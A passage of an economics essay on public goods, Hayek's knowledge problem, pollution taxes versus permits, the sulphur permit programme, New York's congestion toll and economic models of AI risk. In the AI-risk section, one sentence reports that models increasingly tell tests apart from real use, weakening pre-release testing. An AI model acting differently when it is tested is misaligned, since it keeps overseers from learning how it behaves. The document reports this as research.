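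*Why consider the lighthouse a public good?* suggests that owners could have sold light together with port services such as docking and pilotage, which a port can refuse to ships that don't pay. Harbour authorities already did something like this. *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021) compares the costs of English lights in 1831. The harbour authorities collected fees only from ships that entered their own ports, and their lights cost less to maintain than anyone else's, even after allowing for location and type. Their lights were also weaker and served ships near a port. Among the lights for passing ships, those of Trinity House had lower dues and lower collection costs than the private ones, partly because one agent could collect for many lights. Both groups relied on patents, however, so this comparison provides little evidence about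 lights that relied on consent.

Samuelson also thought that a lighthouse owner who could charge every ship should still not do so because, as with Bator's bridge, a toll that kept anyone away would be a waste. Hoppe replies that the same reasoning would justify nationalising half-empty cinemas. Coase instead estimated the waste. In 1971–72 shipowners paid £8.9 million in light dues, while ships trading with Britain cost about £1,400 million a year to run, so the dues added well under 1% to their costs. He thought the dues kept few ships away, if any. Because shipowners paid the dues, they also watched the lighthouse authorities' spending closely.

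### Choosing to be punished

Baumol supposed that people would choose to be coerced along with everybody else, and Rothbard called it absurd to say that anybody could demonstrate such a preference. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested something close to this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), in which 84 people played a game for money over 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose one of two groups and received 20 tokens. Players could keep their tokens or pay them into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members, including those who had paid nothing.

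In a group of ten, each token paid into the fund returns 0.16 of a token to the person who paid it. If everyone pays in all 20 of their tokens, each ends up with 32. A player who pays nothing while the other nine pay in all of theirs ends up with 48.8, which is 16.8 more. The households by the river face payoffs with the same structure.

In one of the groups, the game ended there. In the other, players could then spend tokens to punish or reward other members, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. If six of the nine who had paid each spent one token to punish the free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens and would have done better to pay. Players in both groups had another 20 tokens at this stage, so punishers were spending their own money.

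Only about a third of the players chose the group with punishment in the first round. By the last round more than nine in ten were in it, and they were paying nearly everything they had into the fund. Payments in the other group fell almost to nothing.

That collapse counts against Rothbard's claim that people shirk only because the state provides things, since people in the group without punishment shirked even though nobody was collecting taxes. The experiment supports Baumol more than Rothbard expected. The players chose, with money at stake, to join a group whose members could fine them, which is a demonstrated preference by Rothbard's own definition.

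But players in the group with punishment could leave it at no cost at the start of the next round. Hoppe argues that people accept coercion voluntarily only if they can withdraw their acceptance, and that an organisation that lets them do so is a club, not a state. The group was a club in this sense, and a follower of Rothbard could describe its fines as terms of membership, like the penalty in a contract among ten households. The few players who still preferred the other group at the end were free to join it, whereas the householder on the hill has to pay the tax.

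The game also left out the hardest part of the river problem, which is that a flood bank protects the houses behind it whether or not their owners have joined anything. Players who moved away from the punishing group lost their share of its fund, so nobody could free ride from outside. Players also knew exactly what each token would earn, and none was in the position of the householder on the hill, for whom the fund was worthless.

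Lighthouse dues came closer to a tax, because the captain of a ship that called at an English port had to pay them. But he could trade elsewhere, and foreign ships that passed without calling paid nothing. People who want to escape a state's taxes usually have to leave their homes, work and friends, and another state will probably tax them wherever they go. If they stay, they show that they prefer staying to leaving, but not that they agree to the tax.

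## What a regulator can know and how governments perform

The ten households by the river could all agree to pay for a flood bank and still build it in the wrong place. One of them may know that the water always comes over first behind the old mill, but an engineer from the capital may not think to ask. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that this kind of ignorance is the main economic problem a society faces. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one person knew everybody's wants and every way of meeting them, but no one has all this knowledge.

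Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might be the best people to hold scientific knowledge, but he thought economists neglected knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper may know which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager may know of an idle machine. A central office could receive such knowledge only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, although those differences may matter most.

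Prices convey some of this knowledge to people far from its source. In Hayek's example, a tin shortage increases orders for substitutes, and then for substitutes for those substitutes.

In the factory town, experts can find out what soot does to lungs. A foreman may know that sweeping the flues on Sundays would halve the soot, which an expert in an office is unlikely to discover. But the $20 price of the product leaves out the cost of the soot on the neighbours' laundry. Hayek's argument explains why it is so useful for a price to include a cost, but it doesn't show that prices include every cost. He had already made an exception for factory smoke.

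Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, accepts that knowledge is dispersed. But in a 2015 paper discussed on the blog Knowledge Problem, he calls Hayek's claim about statistics "a mystification", at least for regulation. He thinks officials can learn a great deal by publishing draft rules for comment, checking old rules against their results and running randomised trials. The blog replies that these are occasional checks from outside. A restaurant owner soon notices when unhappy diners eat elsewhere, but people unhappy with the office that issues driving licences have to go back to it.

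Hurwitz and Manne (2020), in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, treat regulation itself as a discovery process. They begin by asking why Congress needs agencies to write rules if it already knows enough to tell them what to write. One answer is that agencies can find things out later, but only if someone makes them do so.

### Discoveries that nobody misses

Kirzner's case against regulation, set out in *The Perils of Regulation* (1978), applies even to diligent, honest officials. In *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982), he imagines officials who want only to give consumers what they prefer. They still have no way of finding out where they are wrong. Entrepreneurs learn from profits and lost customers, but an official who sets the wrong price for milk gets neither signal. The official may also step in when entrepreneurs were about to solve the problem themselves.

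Kirzner thought a more serious problem was that rules can block activities nobody has yet imagined. Suppose the town orders every factory to fit a particular filter. An engineer who might have invented a process that makes no soot now has little reason to try, since a factory that used it would have to buy the filter anyway. The missing invention causes no visible shortage or queue, and nobody complains about it. Rules also create new opportunities for profit, and some clever people will spend their time finding ways round the rules.

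In February 2020 Berlin froze the rents of flats first occupied before 2014. The German economists Pekka Sagner and Michael Voigtländer estimated that advertised rents for these flats fell by about 10% and that the number of flats on offer fell by about half. Part of the fall in flats on offer may only mean that landlords found tenants through friends instead of advertising. In neighbouring Potsdam, rents rose faster than expected. A new company called mbly bought landlords' furniture, leased it to their tenants at a price the law did not control, and paid the landlords a monthly fee. As Kirzner would have predicted, the founders had noticed something the legislators had missed, but their discovery added no housing. We can't know whether a builder would otherwise have found a cheaper way to build flats.

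Mises thought that such disappointments lead governments to intervene again. If a government caps the price of milk, dairies with high costs lose money and stop selling it, so families get less milk than before. The government can then give up, or it can cap the price of cattle feed, and then the prices of whatever the feed growers buy, until it controls the whole economy. By the same reasoning, Berlin's legislators would have had to freeze rents in Potsdam, and then in the towns around it. But the process can stop, as it did when Germany's constitutional court struck down the freeze in 2021 because the city had no power to impose it.

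This argument is strong against price ceilings, which make it unprofitable to sell something people want. It is weaker against a tax on smoke, which causes no shortage because the factories are free to raise their price to $50. The factories might move to the next valley to escape the tax, and the government might then want to tax them there, but that chain of interventions is much shorter than the one that starts with a price ceiling on milk.

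Kirzner's argument about missed discoveries also applies where there is no rule. When soot costs a factory owner nothing, the owner has no reason to look for a cheaper filter, and nobody will know which filters a search would have turned up. Since nobody can observe the discoveries missed with a rule or without one, the argument is a reason to prefer rules that leave people free to experiment, but it can't show that having no rule is better.

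### Lotteries and unique events

In the earlier example, the tax office thought the harm from each unit was equally likely to be $10 or $50. Mises would have asked what such a probability could mean. He distinguished two kinds. Class probability applies when we know how a whole class of events behaves, but nothing about a single event except that it belongs to the class. For example, we may know that one lottery ticket in a thousand wins, but nothing that sets our ticket apart from the others. Case probability applies when we know some of the factors that will decide a particular event but not the others.

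Mises thought that only class probability could be expressed as a number. Caplan's example is whether Al Gore would win the 2000 American presidential election. The election would happen only once, so nobody could count how often Gore won it, and for Mises any figure would be at best a metaphor. Rothbard applied this to business, arguing that a firm can insure against fire because fires are numerous and similar, but an entrepreneur has to judge the demand for a new product without odds because it is a unique event.

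Caplan replies that every event is unique. A particular person rolls the dice at a particular time in a casino that may or may not be honest, so we always know more about a roll than that it is a dice roll. If unique events have no numerical probabilities, dice rolls have none either. Caplan also asks how anyone could choose between a certain $10 and an unquantifiable chance of $100. People make such choices all the time, seemingly by judging how likely the $100 is.

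Forecasting tournaments support Caplan. From 2011 the American intelligence agencies' research arm paid for contests in which volunteers estimated the probability of unique political events, such as a certain leader still being in office on a certain date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that events to which the best forecasters gave a 70% chance happened roughly 70% of the time. Although each event was unique, researchers could score the forecasts as a class. Most questions concerned the next year or so, however, and nobody can score a forecast about a kind of accident that has never happened.

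The two kinds of probability are therefore better understood as ends of a scale. A regulator estimating how many people soot will kill next year can look at data from thousands of towns over many years. A regulator estimating whether a new kind of plant will explode has little to count and must rely on judgement, as must the plant's owner and insurer. Refusing to give a number doesn't help any of them, because they still have to decide whether to build.

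Some problems are hard even with plenty of data. *Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* applies Hayek's distinction between simple and complex phenomena to Covid-19. It argues that government action may be warranted in a pandemic, but that it may be impossible to work out an effective policy on many of the social and economic questions.

### Leaving the details to the factories

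The mainstream answer to Hayek is that a tax on harm requires much less knowledge than an order to cut it. Suppose a town wants two factories to emit 20 fewer tons of soot in total. One can cut its soot for $5 a ton and the other for $45. If the council orders each to cut 10 tons, the cuts cost $50 and $450, or $500 in total. If it charges $20 for each ton of soot, the first factory cuts 20 tons for $100 and the second pays the tax. The town gets the same reduction for a fifth of the cost, and the council never learns either factory's costs. The tax also gives a foreman who thinks of a way to cut soot, such as sweeping the flues, a reason to suggest it.

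Hayek's principles fit a pollution tax better than they fit detailed orders to firms. Makovi, in *The Freedom of the Prices*, connects Hayek's theory of prices with his idea of the rule of law, and draws consequences for regulations that tell firms exactly what to do. A tax on soot can be a general rule of the kind Hayek wanted, and it adds the cost of the soot's damage to the price.

The council still has to estimate the harm, which is hard to infer from house prices or filters, and guess how firms will respond. Martin Weitzman, an American economist who had studied Soviet planning, showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a government's ignorance of firms' costs should affect how it intervenes. It can fix the price of pollution with a tax, or fix the quantity by issuing a limited number of permits that firms can buy and sell. If it knew the costs exactly, the tax and the permits would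 give the same result.

Suppose the town's factories emit 100 tons of soot a year. The council expects the first ton to cost $1 to remove, the second $2, and so on, so the fiftieth would cost $50. The fiftieth ton would also do $50 of harm, so the council can tax soot at $50 a ton or issue permits for 50 tons. But suppose each ton turns out to cost $10 more or $10 less to remove than expected. Under the tax, the factories remove 40 tons if costs are high and 60 if they are low, while under the permits they remove 50 in both cases.

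Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the harm rises with pollution. If every ton does $50 of harm, the best amount to remove is 40 tons when costs are high and 60 when they are low. The tax leads to the right amount in both cases, even though the council doesn't know the costs, while the permits hold the factories to 50 tons and lose $50 compared with the best result. If instead the harm rises steeply, so that the last ton does $10 of harm when 40 tons are left in the air and $90 when 60 are left, the best amount to remove is 48 tons when costs are high and 52 when they are low. The permits then come much closer to the best amount than the tax does.

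| Harm from each extra ton | Loss under the $50 tax | Loss under 50 permits |
|---|---|---|
| $50, however much soot there is | $0 | $50 |
| Rises by $4 with each ton in the air | $160 | $10 |

If the cost of removing soot rises by *c* dollars with each ton, the harm rises by *h* dollars with each ton, and costs turn out *s* dollars higher or lower than expected, the tax beats the permits by

*s*²(*c* − *h*) / 2*c*²

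A minus sign means that permits work better than a tax. So the council should use a tax if costs rise faster than harm and permits if harm rises faster, for example where a little more poison in a river would kill all the fish. Mistakes about the harm don't affect the choice in this simple case, because they cause the same error under both. The council has to know which rises faster, which is much less than knowing every factory's costs, but it could still get this wrong.

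### Sulphur permits

The United States tried permits on a large scale. Power stations that burn coal containing sulphur release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles in the air. A 1990 law was meant to cut the power industry's yearly emissions to about half the 1980 level. From 1995 the government gave the dirtiest stations permits to emit a fixed number of tons, and the stations could use, sell or save these permits. It extended the scheme to nearly all other stations from 2000.

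Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the results in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, a drop of 36%, although coal-fired stations generated 25% more electricity. They estimated that trading saved between 15% and 90% of what other kinds of regulation would have cost. The range is wide because nobody can observe the cost of regulation that Congress did not choose.

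Much of the saving came from a source regulators had not planned. After Congress loosened controls on railways in 1980, carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest became much cheaper. Many companies switched to this coal instead of buying scrubbers, the expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Hayek would have recognised this as a use of local knowledge. The cheaper transport also means that emissions would have fallen somewhat without any permits.

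The rules affected inventors too. The economist David Popp studied scrubber patents and found that before 1990, when new power stations had to meet a fixed removal standard, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly better at removing sulphur. After 1990, when each extra ton removed was worth a permit, they improved removal as well. This is good evidence for Kirzner's view that a government order can narrow the search for new ideas, though the price that encouraged the later improvement was also created by the government.

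Schmalensee and Stavins report estimated benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Almost all the benefits come from preventing deaths through cleaner air, so they depend on the value that economists put on a life. Even if the lowest estimate were ten times too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs. Congress had acted mainly to protect lakes and forests, and had largely not foreseen the health benefits that made the result so good.

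The system also lumped together tons of pollution that differed in location, a fault Hayek had described in 1945. A permit covered one ton of sulphur dioxide wherever a station released it, although a ton upwind of a big city does far more harm than a ton over empty plains. Ron Chan and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated that trading saved about $210 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard. But it moved emissions towards the crowded East, and they estimated that it did $2.4 billion more damage to health than if each station had kept within its own permits. This counts against a single national price, though officials could have set different prices for different places, because experts could estimate the differences in harm.

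The Environmental Protection Agency tried to fix part of this problem in 2005 by requiring eastern stations to hand over more permits for each ton, and the price of a permit rose above $1,000. In 2008 a federal court rejected the new rule, and the agency's later replacement restricted trading between states. By 2012 a permit sold for less than a dollar at the government's auction, so the permits that companies had saved by cutting their emissions early were almost worthless.

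### The Manhattan toll

Pigou's two roads have a modern counterpart in New York. A driver who enters a crowded street and delays 600 others by one second each uses up ten minutes of other people's time without paying for it. Since 5 January 2025, most drivers who enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times have paid $9. The money goes to the city's trains and buses, and *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026) reports that it came to $500 million in the first year.

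The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs those trains and buses, reported that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in 2025, a fall of 11%. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cody Cook and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to compare traffic speeds in New York with those in other American cities. They found that cars in the zone moved about 15% faster in the first months and traffic also sped up on roads leading to it.

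Faster traffic doesn't prove that the toll made people better off, since some gave up trips they wanted to make. But anyone kept away by a $9 toll valued the trip at no more than $9 above their best alternative. If the losses were spread evenly between nothing and $9, they averaged $4.50, or about $120 million for 27 million trips. About 218 million trips still took place, so the time saved would cover those losses if it was worth 56 cents a trip, which is just over a minute at $30 an hour. A 15% rise in speed from 8 miles an hour saves about two minutes on a two-mile drive.

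This rough calculation leaves out the cost of the cameras and staff, the vehicles that pay more or less than $9, and the passengers whose buses moved faster. It also treats one person's dollar as equal to another's, which Rothbard would not allow. But it needs no estimate of the harm from each car, and its answer seems unlikely to be badly wrong in the first year.

Charles Komanoff, who had long campaigned for the congestion toll, wrote in August 2026 on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page that the toll had never been about air quality. He thought a new report from the city's health department should end misplaced concerns about regional air.

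The $9 rate came from a budget target and an election, not from an estimate of the harm. A 2019 state law required officials to raise enough money to support $15 billion of borrowing, and they settled on $15 a car. Weeks before the toll was due to start in June 2024, the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, postponed it indefinitely, then brought it back at $9 after that year's elections. A toll that is too low still corrects some of the harm, as the table of mistaken taxes showed, but the episode gives no reason to think that officials will look for the right rate.

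Drivers also cannot be sure the toll will last. The federal government withdrew its approval in February 2025, and the MTA sued. Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA in March 2026, and the federal transport department appealed in June (Yemi, *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge's 'breathtaking' rebuke*). The department's lawyers argue that an agency may change its mind at any time. In July the appeals court rejected a separate challenge from two suburban counties. The toll was still running in November 2026, with the federal appeal undecided. That month the federal government offered other cities $100 million for traffic schemes, which could include tolls like New York's (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

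Hayek wanted rules that people could foresee and plan around. A family deciding whether to sell its car, or a firm deciding whether to deliver at night, can't plan around a price that an agency claims the right to abolish whenever its priorities change.

### Ignorance and self-interest

These cases involve two kinds of government failure. Austrians object that officials may not know enough to improve on the market. The public choice school objects that officials may know enough but do something else because it suits them. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because honest officials would still not have foreseen the furniture company in Berlin, and complete knowledge would not stop officials from wanting to win elections.

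Coal is mainly a case of the second. In 1977 Congress required new power stations to remove a set share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the rule in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) to an alliance between environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared losing customers to cleaner coal from the West. When the 1990 law let power stations choose their own method, Illinois passed an act to keep its stations burning Illinois coal, and a federal court struck it down in 1995. The legislators knew that western coal was cleaner and passed the act for that reason. In 2021 West Virginia's utility regulator set two power companies a target of running their coal plants at 69% of capacity, although people in the state breathe the smoke.

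Public choice economists explain this by how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a law protects 10,000 miners' jobs and is worth $20,000 to each miner, or $200 million in all. It costs 10 million other people $30 each in higher bills and worse health, or $300 million. The miners will follow the vote closely, give money and call their representatives. Hardly anybody will do that to save $30. The losers have the same free-rider problem as the households by the river, so the law passes even though its costs exceed its benefits by $100 million.

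Bruce Benson, an American economist, argues that both public choice and the rival Chicago theory of regulation have neglected the passage of time, limited knowledge and entrepreneurship, which Austrians emphasise. Limited knowledge and political pressure both matter as explanations of government failure because they call for different remedies. Trials, reviews and taxes that leave decisions to firms help officials who don't know enough, but they do little about a legislature that is protecting a local industry. Courts helped with the second problem in Illinois, and Pigou put his hopes in commissions whose members were safe from most electoral pressure.

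Anyone who says a government has failed needs a standard to judge it by, just as critics of markets do. A review of research, *Regulatory failure (2022)*, observes that arguments about the subject are often really about what people expect of regulation. The sulphur programme failed by the standard of an ideal policy, because it ignored where people lived and later collapsed, but it was a great success judged against the air that Americans breathed in 1990. Demsetz's warning against judging real arrangements by an ideal applies to governments as well as markets.

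### Whether AI could supply the missing knowledge

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that artificial intelligence may weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. AI can turn unwritten know-how into a form others can use, and it can process far more of it than a human manager can. Their paper is mainly about who will own and control firms, but the same reasoning could apply to a regulator.

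Austrians have answered earlier versions of this idea. Don Lavoie, an American economist of the school, argued in the 1980s that better computers would not solve Hayek's problem, because people cannot put much of what they know into words and reveal it only by competing. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela made a similar case against "technosocialism" in 2023, arguing that people create the relevant knowledge as they trade. On this view, a planner could not get the data until the market had produced it.

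AI could help with some of what a regulator needs to know. Cheap sensors and a good model of the wind could show which chimney each ton of soot came from and how much harm it did, which would have let officials price sulphur by location. AI would help less with predicting what a foreman might think of next year, or what people would pay for a product that doesn't exist, because there is nothing yet to record. Firms would have a reason to feed the regulator's system misleading data, and they could use their own AI to look for new gaps in the rules. AI would have made no difference to the Illinois coal act, because the legislators already knew which coal was cleaner.

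## Economic models of AI risk and the Austrian replies

Economists who worry about AI mostly reason as Pigou did about smoke. An AI developer collects the revenue from its systems, but strangers bear much of the harm when criminals use those systems to commit fraud or attack a hospital's computers. These victims have as much trouble suing as the neighbours of forty small factories, because they seldom know which system the criminals used.

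Buyers also find it hard to judge what they are buying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use, and that policymakers know little about how developers test their systems. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they won't pay extra for care. Arrow described the same difficulty in insurance, though there it was the seller who couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones.

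Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", though they recommend no policies. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Competition makes the dilemma harder, since a developer that stops to gather evidence may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

### Racing at a loss

Suppose two firms can try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The first to succeed earns $100 billion if nothing goes wrong. There is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would be as bad for each firm's owners as losing $600 billion, whether or not their firm had taken part.

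A firm that was sure to win would expect to gain $80 billion and lose $120 billion, so neither would build AGI if it knew the other would stay out. But if one firm expects the other to go ahead, its expected loss is $120 billion whether or not it joins. Joining gives it an even chance of winning, which is worth $40 billion, so it joins. The other firm reasons the same way, and each ends up expecting to lose $80 billion, though both would prefer that neither had built AGI.

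Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a fuller version, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. They find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, and that above it they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate".

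They conclude that restricting computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety. Mergers can help, and so can a public project that puts safety first. A firm that convincingly promises to go slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this explains why a company might ask for regulation while investing billions, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each company. A public choice economist would add that rules and mergers also protect existing companies from new competitors, and the model doesn't rule out that motive.

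Even the effect of extra competitors depends on the assumptions. With an earlier model in *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make a race less reckless. The example of the two firms shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm raises the chance of disaster by joining. With one rival, it would join as long as the chance of disaster stayed below about 26%. With nine rivals, it would have only one chance in ten of winning the prize, so it would join only if the chance of disaster stayed below about 21%.

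Nobody has observed the prize, the chance of disaster, or how much safety spending reduces that chance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, cites the closing of safety teams at leading laboratories as evidence that American and Chinese developers are cutting safety work to gain speed. The closures fit the theory, but a laboratory might also close a team because it had moved the work elsewhere or because the team had achieved little.

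Competition can make firms too slow as well as too fast. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can either release a system now or test it privately first. The first to release wins more customers, but its rival also learns from the release whether such systems are safe, because the two are built on similar technology and probably share faults. When the risk is low, both may rush to release before they should. At a higher risk, each may wait for the other to experiment. When the risk is very high, neither releases anything, which also maximises their joint profit.

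Choi and colleagues call the rush a market failure and think it justifies regulation. But they show that making a firm pay for all the harm it does can be a mistake. Suppose a safe system would bring its only developer $10 billion in profit and its customers another $30 billion in benefits. The developer receives a quarter of the gain, so it weighs gains against harm as society would only if it also bears a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, as Rothbard wanted, it would hold back some systems worth releasing.

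### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Schools, for example, may be unable to stop the use of chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

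Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If a disaster is coming in 20 of 100 possible worlds, after 20 years on average, it will have happened in about 13 of those 20 by the twentieth year. People who have seen no disaster by then are in one of the other 87 worlds, about 7 of which are still dangerous, so the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

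A sector should switch when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *N* and *O* are what the sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology. The current chance that a disaster is coming is *μ*, the chance that it arrives this year if it is coming is *λ*, and the chance that the sector then can't go back to the old technology is *η*. The brackets contain what a trapped sector would lose from then on, first the value of the old technology's future output and then the damage from the new technology beyond what it produces. The damage is *δ* times output, the interest rate is *ρ*, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

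The inputs vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the old technology | 2% a year | Trend in rich countries |
| Interest rate | 4% a year | Chosen to match a risk-free rate |
| Extra growth from AI | 0.6 or 1.8 points a year | A 2023 forecast |
| Chance that a disaster is coming | 20% | Double the median in a survey of AI experts about existential risk |
| Average wait for the disaster | 20 years | Assumed |
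| Yearly damage | 1 to 5 times a sector's output | Assumed |
| Chance that a sector can't go back | 50% | Assumed |

In a sector where the damage would be twice the output, the lower growth forecast implies that after 20 years the new technology produces $113 for every $100 from the old one. The gain of $13 is less than the expected loss of $27, so the sector should wait. After 30 years the gain is $20 and the expected loss has fallen to $18, so it should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it should take about 40 years for every sector to switch, and almost 60 years if AI adds 1.8 percentage points to growth.

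Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its power. If the damage grows at 3.8% a year and the interest rate is 4%, damage in the distant future counts almost as heavily as damage today, while a few years' delay gives up little compared with the benefits of all the years to come. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, they find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

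The expert survey also matters a great deal. With other starting chances and the lower growth forecast, their formula gives these results:

| Chance that a disaster is coming | Years until every sector should have switched |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 20% | 43 |
| 50% | 64 |

Firms would switch to the technology too early because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using it could correct this, but the right tax is hard to find. In a sector where outsiders would bear damage worth twice its output, the tax should start at about 71% of output if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and at five times output if it adds 1.8. A tax office that relied on the wrong forecast could set a tax seven times too high. In the factory town, a tax more than twice the true harm was worse than no tax.

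A uniform tax would also leave sectors adopting in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are the ones that cost firms least. For instance, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen, and leaving the rest free to choose. Regulators would then need only a rough idea of the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about their model's inputs.

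They also assume that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. According to Choi and colleagues, the economist Joshua Gans found that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harm and whether they can undo it. If people learn about harm only by using the technology, waiting gives them no new information.

### Ordinary mistakes

Much of the harm from AI is less dramatic, such as when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency may then lose customers or pay a fine. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several such firms that compete with each other and all use one provider's AI model. The provider chooses how much to spend on making the model safer and bargains with each firm over fees. The firms can then add safety training of their own before they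 compete for customers.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Part of what an agency gains from a better chatbot is business taken from other agencies, which adds nothing to the industry's profit. However, tougher competition doesn't always make AI safer, because it also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for.

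The provider may spend too little on safety. Suppose that $6 million of safety training would save each of ten agencies $1 million, or $10 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider only half of that, it would lose $1 million on the training, so it won't do it. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each negotiates its own fee. A legal minimum standard would make the model safer, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

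Tsoy's model has a better empirical basis than the others in one respect, because it takes the relation between training data and accidents from research on how AI errors fall as developers add data. The bargaining and the customers' demand follow standard economic assumptions. But the model leaves out catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should produce considerable spending on safety for many types of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. It also concludes that developers neglect research into catastrophic risks. The evidence includes reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, but these reports don't show how much more testing would have been worthwhile.

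### Regulators' ignorance and the discipline of customers

Austrians answer that governments know too little to correct any of this. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) argues that Americans debating whether Washington or the states should regulate AI are asking the wrong question, because neither has the knowledge "to determine what AI should become". It also argues that even if they had that knowledge, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into extensive control.

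This is a good argument against officials choosing which AI products people should have. But a government can require developers to test whether a system helps people make biological weapons without knowing what AI should become. Hayek thought that a state could ban a poison without planning the chemical industry. The evidence from Bengio and colleagues gives the Austrians better support, because if tests before release are unreliable, officials may not even learn whether a system is dangerous. The International Center for Law & Economics goes further and calls regulation "almost certain to fail on its own terms", but that prediction seems too confident if nobody can predict how the technology will develop.

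Some mainstream economists also start from the regulator's ignorance. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that Pigouvian taxes fail when developers and regulators disagree about risk and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Suppose a system might do $1,000 billion of harm. Its developer thinks the chance is one in 10,000, and the regulator thinks it is one in 100. If the tax equals the harm done, the developer expects it to cost $0.1 billion, while the regulator expects it to cost $10 billion. A developer that expects to earn $5 billion will release the system, although the regulator expects the harm to be twice the gain. The regulator could raise the tax to make up for the developer's optimism, but only if it knew how optimistic the developer was.

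Guerreiro and colleagues propose instead that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to allow or forbid a wider release. The trial would collect evidence to reduce the ignorance that the International Center for Law & Economics treats as a reason not to intervene.

In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, Jeffrey Depp draws on Hayek, Mises and Kirzner to argue that people often discover AI's uses and dangers only by using it. Rules fixed in advance may therefore prevent the discoveries that would make AI safer. Depp relies instead on customers, who leave firms that disappoint them and move to firms that address their worries about safety.

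Tsoy's results partly support Depp, since competing travel agencies have good reason to stop their chatbots from giving bad advice. But Depp's argument fails when the customer is satisfied and someone else is harmed. A criminal who succeeds in using an AI system to break into a hospital's computers has no reason to switch providers. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, competition leads firms to neglect safety, so it can't be the remedy.

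The most detailed Austrian reply comes from Brazil. Rodrigo Marinho's *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence", 2025) criticises an earlier essay by Acemoglu, *Harms of AI*, for proposing broad regulation. Marinho follows AI's supply chain from lithium in Chile and cobalt in Congo, through chip factories in Taiwan, to programmers all over the world. He argues that no regulator could understand every stage, just as no single person knows how to make a pencil in Leonard Read's essay.

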